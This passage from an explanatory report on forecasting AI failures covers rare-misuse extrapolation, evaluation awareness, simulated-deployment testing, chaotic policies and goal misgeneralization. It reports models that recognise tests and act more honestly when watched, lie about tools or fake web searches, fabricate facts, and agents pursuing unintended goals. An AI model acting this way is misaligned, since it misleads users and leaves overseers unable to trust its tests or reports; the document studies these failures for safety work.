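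When 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for this kind of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the worst query, across all the sizes of test and deployment, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so both are biased, but an overestimate is the safer mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

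The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the bell curve. Since 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

In this experiment the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence for each substance, but a model can give away the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling answers repeatedly and searching them for a telltale keyword. In cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

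Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues reduce the amount needed with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

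The largest deployment in Jones and colleagues' experiments was less than a thousand times the size of the test, while a real one may involve billions of queries. The forecasts also have no error bars, which Jones and colleagues list as future work. Developers instead have the method's record on cases where somebody could check the answer.

### A different mix of queries

Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same pool. Their results therefore show how well the method copes with a larger number of queries, but not with queries of a different kind. They acknowledge this, noting that users may find new applications for a model and that attackers adapt to it. (Why models fail in unfamiliar situations is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

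Small differences in the pool of queries can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. They accurately predicted the worst case among 70% of the reworded requests from the other 30%, but they had split the requests at random, so both parts contained the same kinds of wording.

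A rare-failure rate is therefore meaningful only for a specified set of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts with a fixed random procedure and estimate how often those prompts cause extreme behaviour, such as enormously long answers. They estimate the probability of rare events in stages. If the answers to a tenth of prompts pass a first length threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. As few as 200 runs of a model can be enough. The estimates varied substantially when the researchers changed how they generated prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in actual use.

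As in Young's two-region example, a larger test drawn from the wrong pool only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also differ from real use because the model detects the test and behaves differently. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the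 level of American ones within a few months.

Reading a model's output does not reliably reveal whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 70% on the same scale.

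Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. On an internal measure that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

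*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same statement made little difference (57% and 53%). If Fable 5.2 recognised a test, it would therefore look more honest than it is.

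Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the other result, from a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models often wrote that they were being tested, but their performance depended more on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, and in 22.8% when they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behaviour. The test only approximately matched the real sessions.

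Evaluation awareness may make the measured rate higher or lower than the true rate, so a developer can't correct for it by adding a safety margin.

### Testing on real conversations

One way to deal with both problems is to build the test from real use. OpenAI published a first version of this approach, called "production evaluations", in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. The researchers take a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, remove the account details, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks real replies so that the researchers can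 see how good the forecast was.

The simulated conversations seem to pass for real ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real data. Here are five of the 20, as incidents per 100,000 replies:

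| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, the largest error among the 20 forecasts. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which mattered more than changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

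The method is good at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a standard set of prompts that had caused trouble before. It did less well against a much simpler forecast, that each rate will stay what it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast on only 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. It did better on the behaviours whose rates had changed substantially, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11 comparisons.

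Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools that have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and other aids. When another model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. But OpenAI warned in December 2026, according to Infobae, that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

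Another obstacle is that only the developer has access to the private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outsider to get a rough idea of which failures are common.

Even at this scale, testing can miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 and found none. If their audit would catch anything that appears at least ten times, as they assume, this result rules out new kinds with a rate above about 0.003%. A behaviour just under that limit could still occur almost 30 times in a million replies. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation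 of a million conversations.

### Knowing the rate, missing the event

For failures common enough to count, testing gives a rate with error bars. Calculator hacking, for example, occurred at a rate of 35.2 incidents per 100,000 replies. If that rate holds and incidents are independent, a million replies will contain about 352 incidents, with a 95% chance of between 315 and 390. In practice the error bars should be wider, because Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next.

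The same rate is almost useless for predicting when the next incident will occur. It has a 50% chance of occurring within the next 1,970 replies, a 5% chance of occurring within the first 146, and a 5% chance of taking more than 8,500. Further testing would estimate the rate more precisely but barely change this spread.

Elicitation probabilities can help narrow down which queries will produce a dangerous output. An operator who has measured a query and found it dangerous can block it or watch it closely, but this works only for queries that somebody has already tried. In the invented example, the extrapolation gives the worst of 100,000 queries an elicitation probability of 1.7%, but it does not show how that query is worded or when a user will send it.

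## Chaotic environments: a simulated walker and a change of 0.0005 degrees

In a chaotic environment, where tiny differences grow quickly, a trained system can be hard to forecast even if it makes no random choices and the forecaster knows all the rules. A clear example is a simulated two-legged figure that learned to walk.

### Walkers that start almost alike

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies, neural networks that read the current state of a body and choose its next action. The policies were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good movement. The walker's state consists of 18 numbers, such as the angle of its torso and the speed at which each knee bends. At each step, the policy uses these numbers to choose how to move the joints, and the simulator calculates the next state. Neither the policy nor the simulator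 uses random numbers. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and each step earns up to one point.

Young and Pugeault started one trained walker several times from the same position, changing only the angle of its torso, by 0.0005 degrees in one direction or the other. (Tilting a one-metre pole by that much moves its top by about nine thousandths of a millimetre.) The runs separated after about 50 steps and ended with substantially different totals.

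A walker that starts from exactly the same state repeats the same walk, so the uncertainty is epistemic. But sensors on real robots usually have errors larger than 0.0005 degrees.

### How fast nearby states separate

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast such runs separate. For two runs s and ŝ that start very close together, it is

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (ŝ₀ → s₀) (1/t) ln( |s_t − ŝ_t| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| )

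The fraction is the factor by which the gap between the runs has changed after t steps. Taking its logarithm and dividing by t gives the average growth rate per step. If a gap of 0.001 becomes 0.008 in three steps, the rate is ln(8)/3, or about 0.69, so the gap doubles at each step on average. Nearby runs converge when λ is negative, and the gap neither grows nor shrinks exponentially when λ is zero.

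In a chaotic system, nearby runs separate but stay within a limited region. A positive exponent shows only that they separate, and they could keep doing so without limit. To check for chaos, Young and Pugeault therefore estimated one exponent for each dimension of the state and added them up. A negative sum means that a small cloud of nearby states shrinks in volume even while it stretches in some direction.

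A computer can't take the limits in the formula, so the researchers approximated them. They started runs 0.0001 units apart, followed them for 1,000 steps, and shrank the gap back every 10 steps to keep it small. They averaged the results over 20 starting states.

Young and Pugeault compared three training algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven tasks. Three simple tasks had a state of four numbers: moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four had a state of 18 numbers. In three of them the walker had to stand, walk or run, and in the fourth a two-legged "cheetah" had to run. They trained each algorithm on each task with three random seeds, producing 63 policies. For comparison, they measured every task with a controller that took no actions.

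| Controller | λ on the simple tasks | λ on the complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero | Zero |
| SAC | Negative | Positive |
| TD3 | Negative | Positive |
| Dreamer V3 | Slightly positive | Positive |

Every positive exponent came with a negative sum, so these systems were chaotic rather than merely unstable.

### Chaos in the loop between policy and body

The zeros in the first row suggest that the chaos does not come from the simulated bodies alone. But a walker that takes no actions collapses and never enters the states that a walking body passes through, which weakens the comparison.

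The cart-and-pole task gives better evidence, because SAC and TD3 drew nearby states together while Dreamer V3 drove them apart in the same simulator. The difference must therefore come from the policy. But the environment matters too, since SAC and TD3 produced stable motion on the simple tasks and chaos on the complex ones. The exponent is a property of the policy and its environment together.

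Chaos can arise even when both the policy and the environment are simple. Suppose a cart stands at position s on a line, and an action a moves it to s + a. If the policy always chooses a = 0, the gap between two carts never changes, and λ is zero. If it chooses a = −s/2, each cart moves halfway to the centre, so the gap halves at every step and λ is −0.69. If it chooses a = 1 − 2|s| − s, the cart moves to 1 − 2|s|. A cart that starts between −1 and 1 then stays in that range, but small gaps double at every step, so λ is 0.69. Carts that start at 0.3 and 0.301 are at 0.6 and 0.632 after five steps.

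Examining only the third policy, or only the rule for moving the cart, would reveal nothing chaotic. To find out whether a policy behaves chaotically, a developer has to test it in the environment where people will use it, because an exponent measured in one environment may not hold in another.

Young and Pugeault also calculated exponents for the rewards. On the simple tasks, these were negative for all three algorithms, including Dreamer V3. The cart and pole controlled by Dreamer V3 kept moving in ways nobody could forecast for long, but they stayed within a region where the reward was high, so the reward was predictable. On the complex tasks, the rewards were chaotic too. A walker with a good average score could do badly after a tiny change to its start, so a user could learn little about the worst case from the average.

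### A penalty on divergence

Since the policy contributes to the chaos, a developer can try to reduce it by training the policy differently. Young and Pugeault did this with Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and improves its policy on futures that the model predicts. The predictions contain some randomness, so repeating one from the same start gives a slightly different future. During training, Young and Pugeault had the model predict three futures from each start and measured how far these spread apart. They added the spread to the quantity that training minimizes. The policy could then reduce this quantity by earning more reward or by making its future less sensitive to small differences.

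| Task | λ without penalty | λ with penalty | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Balance pole | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Swing pole up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker stands | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker walks | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker runs | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
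| Cheetah runs | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative on only one. The largest reduction on a complex task was 61%, for the standing walker, compared with 13% for the walking one. On the pole swing-up task, the penalty made the motion more chaotic.

The losses in performance were small. Rewards rose on four tasks and fell on three, and the largest drop was 8%, for the cheetah. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

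Young and Pugeault then added random noise to everything the policies observed, as a poor sensor would. The policies trained with the penalty scored clearly higher than those trained without it on four of the six tasks, and about the same on the other two. One of those two was the standing walker, where the exponent had fallen most, so a lower exponent does not guarantee better performance under noise.

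### The prediction horizon

If an initial error δ grows to δ·e^(λt) after t steps, it reaches the largest error that a forecaster can accept, Δ, at

t = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

The prediction horizon is the number of steps before an initial error grows to the largest acceptable error. For example, an error of 0.0005 degrees has to grow 10,000-fold to reach 5 degrees. With Dreamer V3's exponent of 0.1614 for the walking task, that takes roughly ln(10,000)/0.1614 = 9.21/0.1614, or 57 steps. This is close to the point at which the walkers separated, after about 50 steps, although those walkers were trained with SAC.

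Redesign can lengthen the horizon more than better measurement can. In the formula, halving λ doubles the horizon, while halving δ adds only ln(2)/λ, about four steps for this walker. With the same errors as before, the penalty lengthens the horizon from 55 steps to 141 for the standing walker and from 57 to 66 for the walking one.

Interpretability does not help much here, since Young and Pugeault already had every weight of the policy and every equation of the simulator. A better understanding of the network might help a developer design a less chaotic one, but it would not let anyone forecast the existing walker further ahead.

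### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a simulation, δ can be as small as the computer's number format allows. The physical world sets a stricter limit, which Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* for a ball bouncing between three round disks. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed, so the only difficulty is knowing exactly where it started.

Imagine two balls that approach a disk of radius R on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart.

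1. A ball whose path passes a distance b from the disk's centre hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two balls therefore hit at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ).
2. Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface at which it arrived. The two paths, parallel before the bounce, now differ in direction by 2dθ.
3. The balls travel at least the distance L to the next disk. By then the gap between them is at least L × 2dθ, which equals 2L·db/(R cos θ).
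4. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the gap has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 5, so 12 bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it.

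Per bounce, λ is ln(5), or 1.61. The horizon formula gives the number of bounces before the error reaches 2 cm:

| Initial error | Bounces |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
| 1 millionth of a millimetre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement buys ln(1,000)/ln(5), or about 4.3, more bounces.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the smallest possible error, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a speed. The limit is less strict than he suggests for something as heavy as a pinball. An 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second between bounces could in theory have a position precise to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would make about 22 bounces predictable. In practice, the atoms in the disks it hits vibrate, so 12 is more realistic. The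 correction still supports his main point, because making the error ten million times smaller less than doubles the number of bounces that can be predicted.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger concludes that chaos limits how skilled even an arbitrarily intelligent player can be, because planning requires predicting where the ball will go. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson extend the argument to other chaotic systems and suggest that parts of human behaviour may also be chaotic, which would make people harder for a very capable AI to manipulate.

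The limit on forecasts is sound, but it doesn't support the conclusion about skill. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players do very well. They catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to them, and keep it away from the disks. They don't need to know where the ball would be after 12 bounces because they rarely let it bounce that many times.

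A player who can't avoid the disks might still control the ball by correcting it often. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre before each bounce and nudge it back on course. With a growth factor of 5, the error would be about five thousandths of a millimetre at the next correction. It would stay that small even over a thousand bounces, because the machine would only need to predict one bounce ahead. Engineers use the same principle to steady unstable systems such as the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor.

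SAC and TD3 similarly learned policies for the cart and pole that corrected small differences at every step, so nearby runs converged. A rough measurement of the starting state is then enough to forecast what such a system will do.

Correction works only if the agent can act quickly and strongly enough. A robot can adjust its balance many times a second, but nobody can steer a storm this way. When people can observe a system but not control it, the limit on forecasts still limits what they can achieve.

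### Unpredictable paths, predictable statistics

Forecasters can also predict how often each kind of result will occur, rather than the exact path. A standard example is the logistic map, in which each number s in a sequence is followed by m·s·(1 − s). With m = 4, two sequences that start almost alike soon follow unrelated paths. Yet from almost any starting point, a sequence spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9.

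Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but they give two exceptions. The statistics may change unpredictably over time, or the system may have several long-run patterns and its starting state determines which one it settles into. In both cases, predictions based on past frequencies can be wrong.

*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) applies the idea to training. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the average future reward from each state. Near a chaotic boundary this average can be misleading, because one start may lead to the goal and another, indistinguishable from it, to failure, and the average matches neither outcome. A "distributional" algorithm instead estimates the whole distribution of possible future rewards.

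They prove that this spread can change smoothly from one state to the next even when single runs separate exponentially. Let Z(s) be the distribution of total future reward from state s, and measure the difference between two distributions by how far, on average, one would have to shift the rewards in the first to turn it into the second. Then

difference between Z(s₁) and Z(s₂) ≤ K_R / (1 − γK_P) × |s₁ − s₂|

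Here K_R limits how sharply the reward changes with the state, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight training gives each step relative to the one before. K_P limits how far apart the distributions of two states' next states can be, relative to the distance between the two states. With γ = 0.9 and K_P = 1, the fraction is 10·K_R, so states 0.01 apart have reward distributions that differ by at most 0.1·K_R.

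The result holds only if γK_P is less than 1. In a fully deterministic system that the agent observes perfectly, each state has exactly one successor, so K_P is the factor by which the gap between two runs grows. If such a system is strongly chaotic, K_P is too large for the condition to hold, so the guarantee does not cover a case like Young and Pugeault's walker. Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that real control problems usually contain enough noise, for example from sensors, to satisfy the condition. This noise makes a single run harder to forecast, but it also blurs the sharp boundaries between success and failure, so the odds of success vary more smoothly.

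In their experiments, distributional training led to higher final rewards on some standard tasks in the control of chaos. They also point to earlier work on balloons in the stratosphere, which can steer only by rising or sinking into a different wind. A distributional algorithm navigated these chaotic winds better than algorithms that learned averages. (Later sections return to cases in which outcomes are easier to predict than actions, for a different reason.)

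### Is the two-week weather limit real?

The pinball's λ can be calculated from geometry, but for most real systems λ comes from a model, so a limit on prediction that seems physical may come from the model too. The best-known example is the two-week limit on weather forecasts, which *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces to work by Charney and colleagues in 1966. Small errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks.

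Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They had GraphCast forecast the weeks after 61 dates in 2020 and compared the forecasts with the actual weather. Then they calculated how each value in the starting conditions had contributed to the error, adjusted all the values slightly to reduce it, and repeated this many times. The final adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns that started from the adjusted values were practically useful for 27.5 days and still detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts at 33 days.

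These were hindcasts, or forecasts of weather that had already happened, and the method needs data on that weather to find the right starting conditions. It has not yet improved any real forecast. Some of the adjustments seem to correct faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. The adjustments reduced GraphCast's error after four days by 62%, but when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21%.

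*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a deeper doubt about AI weather models. In the horizon formula λ is constant, so every halving of the initial error adds the same extra time, and in theory the horizon can grow without limit. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors are thought to grow fastest, because a gust changes faster than a storm. Each halving then adds less time than the one before. If the first halving added two days and each later one added half as much as the one before, all of them together could never add more than four days. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and the reason for believing that the horizon has a fixed limit.

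AI weather models are chaotic, but they do not reproduce the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast changes. They tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had an exponent about eight times too small, but it forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than a network trained on the full data. The official versions of Pangu-Weather follow the same pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a time, which shows growth resembling the butterfly effect.

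GraphCast may therefore lack the mechanism thought to impose the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim answer that their hindcasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the model, which would be hard to explain if small errors always ruined large patterns within two weeks. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also caution that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong where it disagrees with physics simulations, since those have faults too. The two-week limit now looks less certain, but finding a starting condition with hindsight doesn't show that a forecaster could have found it in time.

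### Text generation as a dynamical system

Text generation is also a loop in which small differences can grow. Several studies from 2026 apply chaos theory to it, but they measure different things, and none gives a Lyapunov exponent for ordinary text.

The closest is Jaca and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in reason*. They gave a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights the same prompt many times at temperature zero, each time with a tiny random change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. About 90% of the pairs of runs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produced identical tokens, and the internal difference sometimes even shrank. Then, at some point, the difference tipped the choice of a token, and the two texts quickly moved apart. (Rounding differences between identical requests can start the same process.)

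This is sensitivity to small changes, but not the smooth exponential growth that the Lyapunov exponent describes. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the exponent can't be reliably estimated overall because a model outputs whole tokens. They instead use the number of tokens before the first difference.

They also found that the disturbance persists as long as the model can still attend to the prompt. When the model could attend only to the current token, the texts never separated. With a window of a few tokens, they separated almost at once. With a medium-sized window, the texts stayed identical because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before it could change any token. With a large window, they separated, but later than with the small one.

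*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) examines how changes to the input affect a single step, from the input to the scores for the next token, in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The smallest changes disappeared in rounding and left the output exactly the same. Somewhat larger changes set off rounding errors that grew from layer to layer and made the output jump erratically. With still larger changes, the output responded to the change itself. Greater numerical precision moved the boundaries between these ranges but did not remove the erratic range.

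Islam and colleagues also created a near-tie between two tokens for the prompt "The capital of France is" and tested a fine grid of changes, none larger than about a hundred-millionth. Roughly 16% of neighbouring points on the grid had different winning tokens. The experiment covers one token, so it does not measure how differences grow over a whole text.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) measures a true Lyapunov exponent for an altered kind of generation. At each step, the model feeds back a blend of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one, so its state can change smoothly. The experimenter also shifted the internal activity of a small Qwen model in a chosen direction. In one run with this model, the largest exponent was 0.091 per step, which means small differences doubled about every eight steps. Yet the most likely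 token kept following the same cycle of seven tokens, so the text a reader would have seen was completely predictable even though the exact internal state was unpredictable in the long run.

Ordinary models can also get stuck in repetition, which is the opposite of chaotic divergence. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured how such loops end in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of models. At a low temperature T, the chance of leaving a loop during one repetition is approximately

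m × exp(−Δ/T)

where Δ is the smallest gap between the score of a repeated token and that of its closest rival, and m is the number of places where that smallest gap occurs. With one such place and a gap of 4, the chance is 1.8% at temperature 1 and 0.03% at temperature 0.5. In twelve GPT-2 loops, the effect of temperature matched the gap to within about 12%. The gap also widened as the text repeated itself, before levelling off, so a loop became harder to leave the longer it lasted.

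Farid lists the exponent for ordinary generation among the open problems. If this exponent is positive, an early mistake should grow roughly exponentially over the tokens that follow, and a developer could estimate how long an agent can work before a small slip changes everything after it. Developers can count the tokens before two runs first differ, but they cannot tell from that count whether the runs will still reach the same answer.

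## Distribution shift: a game agent that ignored the coin

Distribution shift can make a system hard to predict in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas chaos can do so even in surroundings its developers know well. A system may behave well in every test, then do something else just as reliably once conditions change. The standard example comes from a simple video game.

### The coin that moved

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to touch a coin, which earns it a reward. A program generates the levels and can make as many new ones as needed. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably.

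They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent kept avoiding obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level.

Researchers had discussed this kind of failure for several years, but these experiments were the first to demonstrate it. The 2022 version of the paper calls it goal misgeneralization, meaning that after a shift, a system keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. (Saying that a system has a "goal" here means only that describing it this way helps to predict what it does.) Koch and colleagues consider this more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while one with the wrong goal can do more harm the more capable it is.

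The original paper shows its failure rates only in a chart, but Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and give figures. On 50,000 levels with a moved coin, their agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. For comparison, they wrote a simple policy that only moves right, with random jumps, and it got the coin 55.50% of the time. The coin often lies in the path of anything moving right, so the trained agent may often have reached it without trying to. Its advantage of 3.63 points could come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one of their pictures, the agent is jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

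### Two goals that earn the same reward

Armstrong and colleagues adapt a formal definition from the original paper. Let R be the intended reward, which is 1 when the agent first touches the coin. Let R′ be a different reward, which is 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end. Write E for the training levels, E′ for the levels with a moved coin, π for the agent's policy, and π^R and π^R′ for the policies that do best on each reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when

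on E: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

on E′: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ ≉ π^R

An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the right-hand end behave alike on the training levels. They behave differently when the coin is moved, and the trained agent then behaves like the one that seeks the right-hand end.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights only in response to reward, and on E the two rewards are always equal. An observer who starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely should still think so after 100,000 levels in which both goals lead to the same behaviour. Testing on new levels with the coin in its usual place can show whether the agent has memorised its training levels, but not which goal it has, because an agent with either goal would get a perfect score. As in Young's two-region problem, a single level with the coin in the middle gives more evidence about the goal than any number of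 ordinary ones.

The same thing can happen without a neural network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learns how Alice books flights. It looks for weights on price, stops and night flights that explain her past choices, then books the flight with the highest total. Alice's true weights are −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. The program happens to find +1, −5 and +2.

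| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Total with Alice's weights | Total with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights explain why Alice chose A over B and C. If a later search offered only D and E, Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the program would book the expensive one at night. Her past choices accurately showed that she dislikes stops, but they didn't show how she felt about price or flying at night.

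When the training data fit more than one goal, the training method's inductive biases, or built-in tendencies, determine which one the agent learns. Koch and colleagues list some properties that make an agent likely to learn an unintended goal: the goal is simpler than the intended one, earns feedback more often, or is easier to predict. "Keep moving right" is simple because it does not require recognising coins. But inductive biases are hard to foresee in detail. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to fetch a yellow gem from a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It chose the star almost every time, although nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape.

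Even "get to the end of the level" was a slightly wrong description of the CoinRun agent. The training method produces a policy, which acts, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Anyone relying on the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

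The failure was easy to reduce once researchers knew about it. They trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. At only 2%, agents skipped the coin and went to the end roughly a third as often as before. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels in which running past the coin earns nothing.

### Fifty classifiers with the same score

CoinRun is an artificial case. Shah and colleagues caution that many examples of goal misgeneralization, including their own, were built to fail, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They looked for a related problem in ordinary training procedures for images, text and medical data. They call a procedure underspecified if it can produce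 many models that do equally well on the standard test but differ in other ways.

They train the same model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They check that the copies get similar scores on the standard test, then run stress tests on them under changed conditions.

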